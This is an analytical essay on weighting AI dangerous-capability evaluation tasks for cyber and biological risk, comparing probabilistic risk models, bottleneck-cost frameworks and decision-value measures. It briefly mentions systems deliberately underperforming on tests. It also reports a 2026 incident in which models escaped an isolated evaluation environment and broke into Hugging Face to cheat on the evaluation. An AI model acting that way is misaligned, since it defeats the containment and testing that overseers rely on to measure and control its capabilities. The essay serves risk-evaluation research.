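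The last step is Monte Carlo sampling. A computer repeatedly picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from distributions fitted to that expert's answers, and calculates the average yearly damage. The resulting range of estimates supports statements such as "there is a 90% chance that expected damage exceeds $1 billion". The range reflects the experts' uncertainty about the average, not how much damage varies from year to year. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling rare, extreme losses separately, because their estimates probably understate such losses.

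### From benchmark scores to the model

The results for "state of the art" AI refer to October 2025. By then, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 55% of a set of 37 Cybench tasks, and OpenAI's Codex, running o3, had found 12.5% of the vulnerabilities in BountyBench. Much stronger systems have come out since. The team also ran the probabilistic models for a "saturated" setting, in which AI reliably solves every task on both benchmarks, and those results may now better reflect current AI.

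The models assume that a system solves every task up to some level of difficulty and none beyond it. Real systems don't behave this way, so the team had to improvise a way to turn a score into an input. In a difficulty ranking of 47 BountyBench tasks, Codex had solved numbers 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. The team added these positions to get 113, then found the longest run of tasks, starting from the easiest, whose positions add up to no more than that. The run ends at task 14, because the numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105 and including task 15 would bring the total to 120. The model therefore treats Codex as able to solve twelve tasks that it failed and unable to solve the three hardest that it passed.

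This procedure itself assigns weights to the tasks. Each solved task counts in proportion to its place in the ranking, so task 41 counts almost fourteen times as much as task 3. That ratio comes from a language model's judgement of difficulty and a convenient sum, and nothing in the causal model justifies it. A different conversion rule could place the same system at a different level and change every later number. For Cybench, three ways of converting the score gave nearly the same level, but the team reports no such comparison for BountyBench.

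Murray and colleagues don't publish task weights. The closest they come is calculating total ransomware risk at every combination of the two benchmark levels, which shows how fast the risk rises along each benchmark. The experts' estimates rose more steeply along BountyBench, and Murray and colleagues can't say why. BountyBench may be more relevant to real attacks, or the five tasks they chose from it may cover a wider range of difficulty than the five from Cybench. If the second explanation is right, part of BountyBench's extra weight would come from how far apart the chosen tasks are in difficulty.

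One objection is that two sets of coding and security puzzles are poor stand-ins for whole attacks. The experts in the ransomware study felt this most strongly about the final stage, getting the victim to pay. They disagreed with each other more about this stage than about most others, and many found it hard to infer anything about negotiation from a benchmark of software vulnerabilities. Some pointed out that the skills of older AI systems tended to improve together, so a system that was good at programming was usually also good at negotiating, but newer training methods can produce a system that excels at technical work without writing much better.

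Murray and colleagues accept that the fit is poor and defend the benchmarks as the best available option. A controlled study comparing attackers with and without AI would be more direct, but nobody can run one on state espionage agencies. Such a study would also cover only existing AI systems, while experts can estimate what a future system could do if it solved harder tasks. Nuclear engineers rely on expert judgement for similar reasons. Adding benchmarks adds a lot of work for experts because the number of combinations multiplies. With two benchmarks per factor and five levels each, an expert would face 250 sets of estimates per round instead of 50. SaferAI is working on other indicators, including tests on simulated networks and reports of real incidents.

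This argument supports the total risk estimate better than it supports the weights. As long as technical and social skills improve together, a technical benchmark can predict the overall risk reasonably well. The weights, however, have to attribute that risk to the right abilities. If a new system became far more persuasive but no better at finding vulnerabilities, its benchmark scores and estimated risk would stay the same.

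### Where the modelled increase comes from

In seven of the nine models, AI at the October 2025 level raised the estimated risk above the baseline. The estimate rose most for amateur phishing, because AI systems could already write personalised emails and gather information about the recipients. The estimates were significantly higher again for AI that saturated the benchmarks.

In the Shapley attributions by Murray and colleagues, the same factor could explain most of the change in one scenario and almost none of it in another. The number of attempts per actor was never the largest contributor, because the simulated experts expected fear of the police or lack of infrastructure to limit attackers.

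A similar calculation divided the rise in the probability of success among the tactics. The paper's summary lists three that gained most: initial access (getting into the network), execution (running the attacker's software there) and impact (doing the damage). The detailed results add lateral movement (spreading to other machines) and privilege escalation (gaining more rights on a system). The order varied by scenario, so anyone who wanted a single set of cyber weights would also have to decide how much each scenario counts, which the nine models don't specify.

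Some of the attributions are negative, which would mean that AI made attackers worse. In the espionage scenario, all four factors fell below the baseline at the October 2025 level. This partly reflects the simulated experts' view that AI tools would slow down or mislead an already highly skilled agency. But Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause. The baseline ranges were often wide and lopsided, and the simulated experts tended to replace them with narrow, symmetrical ones.

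An invented example shows how this lowers the average. The team's formula for the mean of a factor without a natural upper limit is

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose the baseline range for attempts per year runs from 1 to 100, with a most likely value of 10 and a mean of 23.5. A simulated expert estimates that AI raises the most likely value to 12 and gives a range of 8 to 20. The mean falls to 12.7 because the upper end of the range is much lower, so the attribution to attempts is negative even though the expert raised the most likely value. Weights based on these attributions would reward an AI system for making attacks more frequent. The negative values are not evidence that AI hinders attackers until someone separates the effect of the narrower range from the effect of AI.

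The team also used Borgonovo's delta index to measure how much each factor contributes to uncertainty about total risk. The index is the average shift in the distribution of total risk when one factor is fixed at a known value, taken over that factor's possible values. All four factors contributed to a similar extent, and fixing any one left much of the uncertainty in place, so a better estimate of the number of attackers, for instance, would not by itself settle how much harm to expect.

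The delta indices only cover uncertainty that the models include. In the method paper, Murray and colleagues say they leave out the possibility that tests understate what an AI system can do, either because the testers did not try hard enough or because the system deliberately performed badly. Either problem would lower the estimates in all the models at once, and the researchers expect that this possibility would outweigh every other source of uncertainty if the models included it.

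### What the logarithms hide

Because the models only multiply factors together, a factor's Shapley value on a logarithmic scale is the logarithm of its own multiplier, so the shares don't depend on the baseline. In the three-step example, AI triples the probability of skilled work from 0.02 to 0.06, and skilled work gets 58% of the increase. If AI had tripled it from 0.2 to 0.6, the share would still be 58%, although the added loss would be 1,150 units a year instead of 115. An evaluator could get the same shares by asking experts how many times larger AI makes each factor, without estimating any baseline. Ordinary Shapley shares also don't depend on the baseline, as long as the model contains a single pathway without alternatives.

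This weakens the claim that only a complete model can show where the risk comes from. For a single scenario, the experts' multipliers are enough to show that, and the model supplies the list of factors to ask about. Comparing scenarios requires the baseline. Suppose AI raises the loss in one scenario from 100 to 110 units and in another from 1 to 10. SaferAI scales the attributions in each scenario so that their absolute values add up to 100%, so the two increases would look equally large on a chart of shares. On a logarithmic scale, the second increase is 24 times as large as the first. In units of harm, the first is slightly larger, at 10 compared with 9.

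Taking logarithms also removes the interactions between steps, which matter when choosing a safeguard. In the three-step example, the AI system's help with skilled work has a 58% share, but removing that help would prevent 78% of the increase.

SaferAI's total and its attribution also treat disagreement between experts differently. The total comes from drawing all factors from the same expert, while the attribution uses the average of each factor across experts. Suppose one expert thinks that AI will leave two factors unchanged and another thinks that it will multiply both by 10. The average multiplier is 5.5 for each factor, so the shares account for about a 30-fold increase in risk. But the model's total is the average of the experts' totals, which is about 50-fold because the expert who expects a large effect on one factor also expects it on the other.

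Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers but consider the numbers useful for making comparisons and setting priorities. That is reasonable when an error changes all the estimates by the same proportion. For example, the models assume that attackers have full access to the AI system. If safeguards blocked half of all attackers in every scenario, the total would halve, but each scenario's share of it would stay the same. The simulated experts' narrow ranges, however, distort some factors much more than others, so they also distort the comparisons.

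### Estimates in broad bands

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment adapt the nuclear methods in another way. They consider exact probabilities for unprecedented events falsely precise. In their framework, assessors place each scenario in one of nine likelihood bands and one of six severity bands. The likelihood bands run from a chance of at least 1 in 10 down to less than 1 in a trillion, and the severity bands from marginal harm to global catastrophe. A table converts each combination into a risk level from 0 to 9.

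The bands let a team assess a much wider range of risks. SaferAI studies nine cyberattacks in depth, while Wisakanto and colleagues take assessors through a catalogue of a system's capabilities, knowledge, and access to tools and other resources, and of the parts of society it could harm. They would rather have "a mediocre answer to the right question" than an excellent answer to the wrong one. In one exercise, assessors imagine a single capability at its highest plausible level while everything else stays fixed, which is close to a verbal version of risk achievement worth. Assessors also trace pathways step by step and must record their evidence and assumptions, so much of the argument about auditing applies here too.

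Bands make poor weights, however, because they hide some small changes and exaggerate others. In the three-step example, the chance of at least one successful attack in a year is about 2% without AI and 13% with it. If each band covers a factor of ten, this rise moves the scenario up one band. A system that doubled the chance from 2% to 4% would not move it, but one that raised the chance from 9% to 11% would. A capability's weight would therefore be zero at most probabilities and very large at the edges of the bands.

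The framework also reports the highest risk level among the scenarios in a group instead of adding the risks up. Wisakanto and colleagues do this so that less serious scenarios can't dilute the worst one. The loss of accuracy is fairly small by the method's standards, since even ten equally dangerous scenarios add up to only ten times the maximum, or about one band. But a capability that made nine of the ten scenarios much worse wouldn't change the reported level as long as the tenth remained the worst. When assessors still disagree after discussing their reasons, the framework takes the highest estimate, which again pushes the results upwards. This approach is sensible for finding neglected dangers, but an evaluator can't use it to determine whether one task should count twice as much as another.

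### Risk tiers and the EU Code of Practice

Regulators may not need that much detail. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports on a meeting of experts from government, industry, universities and civil society at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. It proposes sorting AI systems into tiers by expected harm, with safeguards set in advance for each tier. For example, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable but a 5% chance might not. If a system landed in too high a tier, its developer could choose the cheapest safeguards that would bring it down, or a regulator could prescribe safeguards. Four of the 15 authors also worked on SaferAI's models or on the framework by Wisakanto and colleagues, so the memo is not an independent endorsement of the approach.

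Caputo and colleagues recommend numbers only for risks that suit numerical estimates. Cybersecurity is suitable because it has a long record of incidents, and because AI systems will probably cause minor damage through easy attacks before they make severe ones possible. The severity of an AI system escaping human control is much harder to estimate. For risks like that, they recommend tiers based on how much of a harmful scenario has come true. They recommend tiers based on capabilities only if no scenario can be drawn up.

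They also want safety buffers that grow with the measurement error. If the limit for a tier were 150 units a year and the estimate could be wrong by a factor of two, the system in the three-step example would belong in the tier above, because its estimated loss of 135 units could be 270. Such a buffer makes an imprecise total usable, but it doesn't fix a weighted score whose weights are in the wrong proportion, because that error depends on which capabilities a system has.

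A limit for all cyber risk also has to be converted into limits for the modelled scenarios. Murray and colleagues suggest working out how each scenario relates to the wider category it represents. If ransomware against small companies caused 5% of all cyber losses, a $1 billion limit for all cyber risk would become $50 million for that scenario. This assumes that the share remains 5% when attackers use AI, although SaferAI's own results show very different increases across scenarios.

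In the EU, risk modelling is already part of the rules for the most advanced AI models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 is voluntary, but developers can use it to show compliance with the AI Act. Its signatories agree to write scenarios for each systemic risk, to model how the harm could occur using at least state-of-the-art methods, and to estimate its probability and severity. They also define risk tiers by capability and may add risk estimates to them. The estimates can be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative, so SaferAI's dollar figures, the bands of Wisakanto and colleagues, and a well-argued verbal assessment are all allowed formats. The Code does not require developers to derive task weights from any of them.

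## View two: weight the steps that hold attackers back

A full model needs a number for every part of an attack. Some researchers prefer to find the few steps where most attackers fail, called bottlenecks, and test AI systems mainly on those. This approach is common among AI developers and doesn't require knowing how many attacks happen each year or how much damage they cause.

When every step is necessary, an AI system could become far better at an easy step while adding little danger. In the three-step example, perfect help with planning would only double the loss, while perfect help with skilled work would increase it 50-fold.

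Another argument is that people can judge relative effort more easily than absolute probability. A security expert who builds attack tools knows that one stage takes three months and another takes two days, but few people know whether an attacker's chance of success at a stage is 2% or 3%.

Cost and probability can lead to the same weights. Suppose attackers can repeat a failed step until it works, and every try costs the same. Planning, skilled work and delivery then take 2, 50 and 5 tries on average, so they make up 3.5%, 87.7% and 8.8% of the cost. Birnbaum importance gives the same shares when all the probabilities rise by the same amount. The weights no longer match if one failure ends the attack, or if a step is slow but almost always works. For example, three months of programming can make up most of the cost of an attack without being the reason that attacks fail.

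### Google DeepMind's cyber framework

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) give the most detailed version of this approach in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They argue that the main danger of AI in cybersecurity is a sharp fall in costs, which would let more groups carry out attacks that only well-funded ones can afford today. They propose tracking the cost of a basket of attacks, much as economists track the price of a basket of goods to measure inflation.

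The team analysed more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with databases of past incidents. They then chose seven types of attack, which they call archetypes: phishing, malware, denial of service, man-in-the-middle attacks (intercepting communications), SQL injection and cross-site scripting (two ways to abuse websites), and zero-day attacks, which use flaws that the software's makers don't know about. They favoured attacks that are common, cause serious damage and would probably benefit from AI.

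Next the team looked for the bottlenecks, using incident records from Google's security company Mandiant and a survey of ten offensive security experts at Google. The survey covered thirteen very damaging attacks since 2010. For each phase of an attack, the experts estimated the working days and direct expenses that a typical Google security expert would need to repeat it without AI. For seven of the attacks, two experts made independent estimates and could revise them after seeing each other's reasons. For the other six, one expert made the estimates and a second commented. The team converted the days into dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year and called a phase a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10% of the total cost.

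| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance (studying the target) | 7 | 19.2% |
| Weaponization (preparing the tools) | 9 | 35.9% |
| Delivery (getting the tools to the target) | 4 | 8.3% |
| Exploitation (using a flaw to get in) | 4 | 9.8% |
| Installation (securing a foothold) | 2 | 3.2% |
| Command and control (directing the compromised machines) | 3 | 6.4% |
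| Actions on objectives (stealing data or doing damage) | 5 | 17.6% |

The top of the ranking looks fairly solid, since weaponization was a bottleneck in nine of the thirteen attacks. Other figures depend heavily on single cases. Without the 2020 SolarWinds espionage campaign, the share for the actions on objectives phase falls from 17.6% to 11%. The 10% rule also guarantees that every attack has a bottleneck, because the largest of seven phases must take at least a seventh of the cost. If the team had split weaponization into four equal parts, each would have fallen below 10% on average.

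Using a Google expert as the imaginary attacker makes the estimates comparable, but a phase that takes this expert two months may be impossible for a beginner, whatever their budget. The cost shares could therefore understate how much an AI system helps people who lack the skill.

For each bottleneck, the team proposes tests of how much an AI system reduces the attacker's costs, based on its speed, its success rate, the expertise that its user needs and how easily it can repeat the task against many targets. The results would feed into a "cost differential score" for the system. The paper gives no formula for this score, but Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes estimates that could go into one. Experts estimated the cost of each phase, and Google estimated what proportion of the phase AI could automate. The simplest way to combine them is

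cost reduction = sum over phases of (share of cost × proportion automated)

Under this method, each phase's weight is its share of the cost of an attack. By the averages in the table, a system that automated half of weaponization and a quarter of reconnaissance would make attacks about 23% cheaper. Google's experts review its test results and judge whether the system has reached a level of capability that could lead to severe additional harm, rather than combining the results into a weighted score.

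How much a cost reduction changes expected loss also depends on what limits the attacker. An attacker with a fixed budget could afford about 30% more attacks if each cost 23% less. But a criminal group short of trustworthy members, or a government that fears retaliation, might not launch any more.

### Common techniques and harmful ones

In the framework, the team also weights specific attack techniques by how common each one is in real attacks. These weights can differ greatly from weights based on contribution to loss.

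Suppose investigators find 100 requests for AI help with the attack in the three-step example: 70 about planning, 10 about skilled work and 20 about delivery. Weighting by prevalence would give these steps 70%, 10% and 20%. The AI system considered earlier adds 10, 40 and 10 units of loss at the three steps, so weighting by added loss would give them 17%, 67% and 17%. Prevalence would give the smallest weight to skilled work, the step where the system adds the most loss.

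This pattern is likely in practice, because people ask an AI system for help with things it can already do, and few will ask about a step they never reach. Prevalence also doesn't measure damage, so a technique that criminals use daily for small thefts would outweigh one that a state uses once a decade to shut down a hospital system. Rodriguez and colleagues considered severity when choosing the attacks in the basket, but weights based only on prevalence take no further account of it.

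The comparison with inflation suggests a better rule. Statistical agencies weight goods by household spending, so rent counts for more than bread even though people buy bread more often. The equivalent for attacks would be to weight each phase by how often attackers carry it out multiplied by what it costs them each time. These weights would at least measure AI's effect on attackers' total spending, but not its effect on victims' losses.

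Prevalence helps estimate how often attacks happen, which is one factor in expected loss. Prevalence alone gives correct weights only if AI help adds the same expected loss per use for every technique.

### Bottleneck assessments

Developers can also use bottlenecks without weights, by checking whether an AI system can overcome them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, calls this a bottleneck assessment in its report *Frontier Capability Assessments*. Experts identify an ability that attackers lack, such as practical laboratory skills for biological weapons. Evaluators then test whether the AI system can supply it, often by comparing a novice who uses the system with a human expert. If the novice still performs far below the expert, the developer can conclude that the bottleneck remains and that the risk is acceptably low.

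In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (Center for Strategic and International Studies, 2026), Carter Musheno describes two studies that show why the choice of test matters. In one, non-experts who used an advanced AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for a virology task, compared with people who used only the internet. In the other, a laboratory trial with 153 participants, AI models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed a multi-stage procedure. An evaluator who tested only protocol writing would have seen a large improvement at a step that may not be what stops most people.

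But risk can rise even when a bottleneck remains. Suppose an AI system makes planning and delivery certain in the three-step example but gives no help with skilled work. The assessment would show the bottleneck intact, with only 2% of attempts getting past it. The expected loss would still rise from 20 to 200 units a year, because all ten attempts would reach the skilled work and every success at that step would lead to harm. A bottleneck limits the loss, but this is reassuring only if the limit is low enough. If the success rate for skilled work were one in a million, the same system could add at most 0.01 units a year.

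The Frontier Model Forum lists other ways these assessments can go wrong. Experts may name the wrong bottleneck, so a system that fails the test may still help attackers in ways nobody examined. A system that fails with today's tools may pass with tools released a few months later. Attackers may also combine two systems that would each fail alone, one good at ideas and the other good at carrying them out. If a system passes the tests for all known bottlenecks, the Forum suggests moving on to a threat simulation, in which people or AI systems attempt a large part of the attack in a safe imitation.

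### An actor's remaining distance to harm

Musheno argues that evaluators should measure how much closer an AI system brings a particular actor to causing a particular harm. The article compares an attack's requirements, such as expertise, money, materials and staff, to the rungs of a ladder. A state or a well-equipped laboratory already has many of them, while a novice has few. AI can supply some of what is missing, such as a plan or working code, but not enriched uranium or an audience that trusts a propagandist.

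Evaluators would therefore start by specifying a harm, an actor and what that actor already has. They would report which bottleneck the AI system weakens, how this changes the speed, scale, reliability or secrecy of an attack or the expertise it requires, and which human and physical obstacles remain. Musheno would also have them record whether the same AI ability helps defenders.

This corrects a weakness of a single list of bottlenecks, because the hard step differs between actors. The novices in the three-step example make 10 attempts a year and mostly fail at skilled work. Suppose there is also a trained group that makes one attempt a year, with success probabilities of 0.9 for planning, 0.6 for skilled work and 0.05 for delivery. For the novices, raising the probability of success at skilled work adds ten times as much loss as raising the probability for delivery by the same amount.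 For the trained group, raising the probability for delivery adds twelve times as much loss as raising the one for skilled work.

Evaluators could publish separate weights for each actor. To merge them into one set, they would need to know how often each actor tries and how much harm each attempt could do, the estimates this approach was meant to avoid. Counting the steps each actor is missing can't replace those estimates, because one step may take a week of reading and another may require a uranium enrichment plant.

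### Attacks without a single hard step

Some attacks may have no narrow bottleneck to test. *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, a study by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, examines an attack that causes $100 billion in damage. This would take a blackout affecting around 100 million people for about a week, roughly 10,000 times the disruption of any recorded cyberattack on a power grid. The study considers two pathways, one through physical damage to critical equipment and the other through a cascading blackout that the attackers start and then sustain. It did not find one narrow technical skill that holds attackers back on either pathway. The main obstacle seems to be coordinating many different abilities in attacks on dozens or hundreds of targets.

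An attack can be very hard even when each part is easy. Suppose attackers must succeed at 50 independent targets, with a 90% chance at each. Their chance of succeeding at all of them is about 0.5%. Guaranteeing success at one target would raise this to only 0.57%, so no single target deserves special weight. If better coordination raised the chance at every target from 90% to 95%, the overall chance would rise about fifteen times, to 7.7%.

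Supporters of weighting bottlenecks could reply that coordination is itself the bottleneck. That is a fair reading of GovAI's finding, but it changes what evaluators should test. Long exercises with many targets would deserve most of the weight, because short puzzles on single skills would reveal little about the ability to coordinate. Evaluators who look for the phase that takes the most resources could also miss this bottleneck, because coordination is spread across all the phases.

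According to the study, the most capable states may already be able to carry out such an attack, and the prospect of retaliation seems to restrain them outside an active conflict. Technical tests can't measure that restraint, so even a large gain in ability would have an unclear effect on the risk from these states. GovAI concludes that the $100 billion scenario is a poor trigger for costly safeguards designed specifically for it. Attacks that cause $10 billion in damage look qualitatively easier and may provide more useful thresholds. The bottleneck can therefore depend on the amount of harm as well as on the actor.

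### What happens when a bottleneck falls

Weights based on bottlenecks go out of date when AI systems succeed at the tests. If an AI system raised the probability of skilled work from 0.02 to 0.9 in the three-step example, the expected loss would rise from 20 to 900 units a year, and delivery would become the hardest step.

| Step | Probability before | Share of weight before | Probability after | Share of weight after |
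|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 0.5 | 3.5% | 0.5 | 24.7% |
| Skilled work | 0.02 | 87.7% | 0.9 | 13.7% |
| Delivery | 0.2 | 8.8% | 0.2 | 61.6% |

These are Birnbaum shares. Far more attempts now get past the skilled work, so an improvement at another step adds more successful attacks than it did before, even though planning and delivery are no harder. An evaluator who kept the old weights would give delivery 9% of the score when it should have 62%.

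Each step's share of the cost also changes when AI makes another step cheaper. If AI made weaponization free, the average cost in the DeepMind survey would fall by 36%. Reconnaissance's share would rise from 19% to 30%, and delivery and exploitation would both rise above the 10% threshold for a bottleneck.

Google's tests have gone through such a change. In early 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash 50 challenges based on the bottlenecks, and it solved 11, including one of the 12 hardest. By November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro could solve 11 of those 12. Google had expected these challenges to become too easy and had commissioned 13 new ones that simulate whole multi-stage attacks. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them. This suggests that linking the stages had become the next obstacle, although a system that often fails at individual stages would also rarely complete a whole attack.

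That obstacle has weakened too. According to Musheno, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated environment, used a previously unknown vulnerability, moved across systems and broken into the AI company Hugging Face to get information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, lists among current trends AI agents that carry out several stages of an attack with minimal human input. Weights that treated linking stages as a lasting barrier would have needed revision within a year.

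The next constraint may be skilled labour rather than any particular step. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that a shortage of skilled labour has been the main limit on the number of cyberattacks and that advanced AI is removing it. If so, easy steps matter more than the bottleneck argument allows, because they also take up attackers' time. According to GAO, a low-skilled attacker used several commercial AI services in February 2026 to launch a widespread attack on poorly protected devices, using stolen passwords. AI can increase the scale of such an attack without making any difficult technical step easier.

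This change is hard to capture in models of AI risk. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) calculates the added harm on each pathway by treating the additional attacks as a fraction of the existing number, but cautions that the number of attacks may come to depend on AI capability rather than on the number of attackers. In the three-step example, once every step is certain, the loss is 10,000 units a year. Only more attempts or more harm per attempt can then raise it, so tests of the steps would have no weight.

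Evaluators can prepare by testing the second- and third-hardest steps before the hardest one stops holding attackers back. Choosing those steps requires at least a rough estimate of how hard every step is, including those that seem unimportant today. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, still lists analyzing capability bottlenecks, including how AI might remove or shift them, among its suggested projects. It also proposes a shared dataset of past cyber operations, because the evidence is scattered across incident reports, academic case studies and commercial threat intelligence that are hard to compare.

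## View three: weight the tasks whose results would change a decision

Evaluators can't run every test they would like to, so on one view, a task deserves weight only if a developer or regulator would act differently after a high score than after a low one. Even a task that measures a very dangerous step would deserve no weight if its result wouldn't change what anyone does.

*Optimal stopping*, a post by the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that some evaluations now use hundreds of millions of tokens (the pieces of text that language models read and write). The institute built a tool that stops repeating a task once the estimate of a system's performance is precise enough or has stopped changing. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) reports that the tool removed 57% to 97% of the planned trials in evaluations of 200 tasks with ten runs each, without changing the overall conclusions.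 The tool lowers the cost of getting a precise score, but when it stops doesn't depend on how the score will be used. It may therefore keep repeating a task after a rough estimate has settled a decision, or when even a very precise one would have no bearing on it.

### The value of learning one number

Decision theorists measure usefulness of this kind with the expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI), or information value for short. It is the amount that a decision-maker would expect to gain by learning one uncertain quantity exactly before choosing what to do. Straub, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support*, trace its use for ranking the inputs of a model to the late 1990s. Most later work on it has been in medicine. Written in terms of costs, the formula is

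EVPPI = min over a of E[C(a)] − E[ min over a of E[C(a) | x] ]

Here a is an action, C(a) is its total cost, including any loss that still occurs, and x is the uncertain quantity. The first term is the lowest expected cost for someone who has to choose now. The second is the expected cost for someone who learns x before choosing.

In the three-step example, suppose planning and skilled work keep their probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, but nobody knows how well attackers with a new AI system would do at delivery. Experts put an 80% chance on the delivery probability being 0.1 and a 20% chance on it being 0.6, so the average is still 0.2. The developer can add a safeguard that costs 30 units a year and removes 80% of the loss.

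| Delivery probability | Chance | Cost without safeguard | Cost with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown (average 0.2) | | 20 | 30 + 4 = 34 |
| 0.1 | 80% | 10 | 30 + 2 = 32 |
| 0.6 | 20% | 60 | 30 + 12 = 42 |

Without more information, the developer should skip the safeguard and expect a loss of 20. A developer who knew the delivery probability would add the safeguard only if that probability was 0.6, which would reduce the expected loss to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 42 = 16.4. Learning the delivery probability is therefore worth 3.6 units a year, so even a perfect test is not worth running if it costs more than that.

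Learning about skilled work is worth nothing because its probability is already known, even though its Birnbaum importance (the rise in loss per unit of probability) is the largest of the three. Even if the probability were uncertain, that alone wouldn't make it worth learning. Suppose it were equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.03. With delivery at its average, the loss would be 10 or 30 units, and the safeguard is worthwhile only if the loss is above 37.5, so the developer would skip it either way.

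Learning both probabilities is worth 4.2 units, more than the sum of their separate values, 3.6 and 0. If the probability for delivery turned out to be 0.6 and the one for skilled work 0.01, the loss would be only 30 units, and the developer could save money by leaving out a safeguard that the delivery result alone would have justified. Straub and colleagues note that the value of learning several things together can be larger or smaller than the sum of the separate values. Evaluators therefore can't treat information values as weights to be added up.

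The value of testing delivery depends as much on the safeguard's cost as on the risk model. If the safeguard cost 5 units, the developer should add it in every case, so the test would be worth nothing. At 16 units, where the two options look equally good in advance, the test is worth 6.4 units. Above 48 units, the safeguard is never worthwhile, so the test is again worth nothing.

### Importance without relevance to a decision

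Straub and colleagues describe a real decision of this type. Switzerland had to choose among three sites for storing nuclear waste underground, and one criterion was the probability that erosion would expose the waste within a million years. Some uncertain factors could change that probability a lot without changing which site was best. Others affected it less but were more likely to change the choice, so they deserved further study.

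The most useful information can concern an option that the decision-maker would otherwise reject. Their worked example is a choice among three protection systems that cost €13, €15 and €17 million. Without further information, the €15 million system is the best choice. Learning its exact capacity is worth €81,000, while learning the capacity of the cheapest system is worth €459,000, because that system may turn out to be good enough. Learning the cost per unit of excess load is worth only €2,000, even though that cost is quite uncertain, with a standard deviation of a third of its mean.

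Nuclear engineers face the same problem when they compare a plant's estimated risk with a limit. Borgonovo and Cillo (2017), in *Deciding with Thresholds*, point out that ordinary importance measures don't show whether an event could move the plant across the limit. They propose a measure that does, calculated from the limit, risk achievement worth and risk reduction worth. The three-step example shows why these inputs are useful. If the safeguard cost 40 units, the loss would have to exceed 50 to justify it. Certain success at planning would only double the loss to 40, so nothing the developer could learn about planning alone would change the decision.

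The two kinds of ranking sometimes agree. *On the Relationship between Safety and Decision Significance* (Borgonovo, Cillo and Smith, 2018) looks for the conditions under which the components that matter most to safety also matter most to the decision to accept a design. If evaluators could show that such conditions held for a model of AI risk, they could keep the simpler measure. The conditions do not hold in the example above, because skilled work ranks first on one list and last on the other.

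### Tests too weak to justify action

Real tests give imperfect information. Suppose a system always passes a delivery test if the true probability is 0.6, but also passes a quarter of the time if it is 0.1. After a pass, the two cases are equally likely and the expected loss is 35 units, just short of the 37.5 that would justify the safeguard. The test therefore has no value, even though a pass raises the estimated loss by 75%, because neither result would justify the safeguard. A harder test that cut the false-alarm rate from 25% to 10% would be worth 1.84 units, about half the value of knowing the true probability.

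Righetti makes a similar argument about biological weapons in *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* (2024). When a system fails an easy test of biological knowledge, its developer can be reassured. When it passes, sceptics can reply that knowledge is not laboratory skill, or that an amateur would not know what to ask. Few people will accept expensive restrictions on that evidence, so developers move to a slightly harder test and face the same kind of dispute. Righetti would work backwards from a test that could justify such restrictions, such as a controlled trial in which amateurs, with or without an AI mentor, attempt a comparable but relatively harmless project from start to finish.

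Such a trial would be slow and expensive. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, calls the hardest tests of this type "limit evals" and suggests tying them to specific decisions. Evaluators could then design cheaper tests such that a system that failed one would very probably fail the limit eval too. They would weight each cheaper test by how well it predicted the limit eval's result, whether or not it resembled a step in an attack.

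Developers have also made some decisions before the tests could settle them. In 2025, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections without being sure the model needed them, and continued testing. OpenAI turned on its biological and chemical safeguards for ChatGPT agent without "definitive evidence" that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. By July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) listed all three models in the family, including the cheapest, as high-capability in both biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same chemical and biological protections as Claude Opus 5.

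If a company will apply these safeguards anyway, another test of whether a model can help a novice has little value for that decision. It could still matter if a low score would lead the company to lift the safeguards, or if a regulator or customer would act on it. Tests of the next level of danger could be more valuable, but they have no information value if they are already so easy that everyone knows the result in advance. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's clearest evaluations no longer register gains in capability.

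### An automated prototype

Marx also calculated information values for the biological risk model from the weekend hackathon in April 2026. A language model read the policy report, the 2024 *National Blueprint for Biodefense*, and wrote chains of events, each leading from a source of risk through one to five intermediate events to a harm. A program then looked for similar events in different chains. One call to a language model proposed a shared label for each pair, and a second call scored the match from 0 to 10. The program merged pairs that scored at least 8, unless merging them would create a loop. A language model also estimated the probability of each event and the dollar cost of each harm, with ranges for both.

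Marx ranked the intermediate events by betweenness centrality, Birnbaum importance and information value. Betweenness centrality measures how often an event lies on the shortest routes between other events, without using any of the probabilities. The published lists contain the top 50 events for the first two measures and the top 27 for information value.

| Event | Centrality | Birnbaum importance | Information value |
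|---|---|---|---|
| First case goes undetected | 1 | not in top 50 | not in top 27 |
| Vaccines become less effective | 3 | 1 | 13 |
| Contact tracing fails | 4 | 26 | 9 |
| First wave spreads unchecked | not in top 50 | 3 | 1 |
| Agencies' policies contradict each other | not in top 50 | 42 | 3 |

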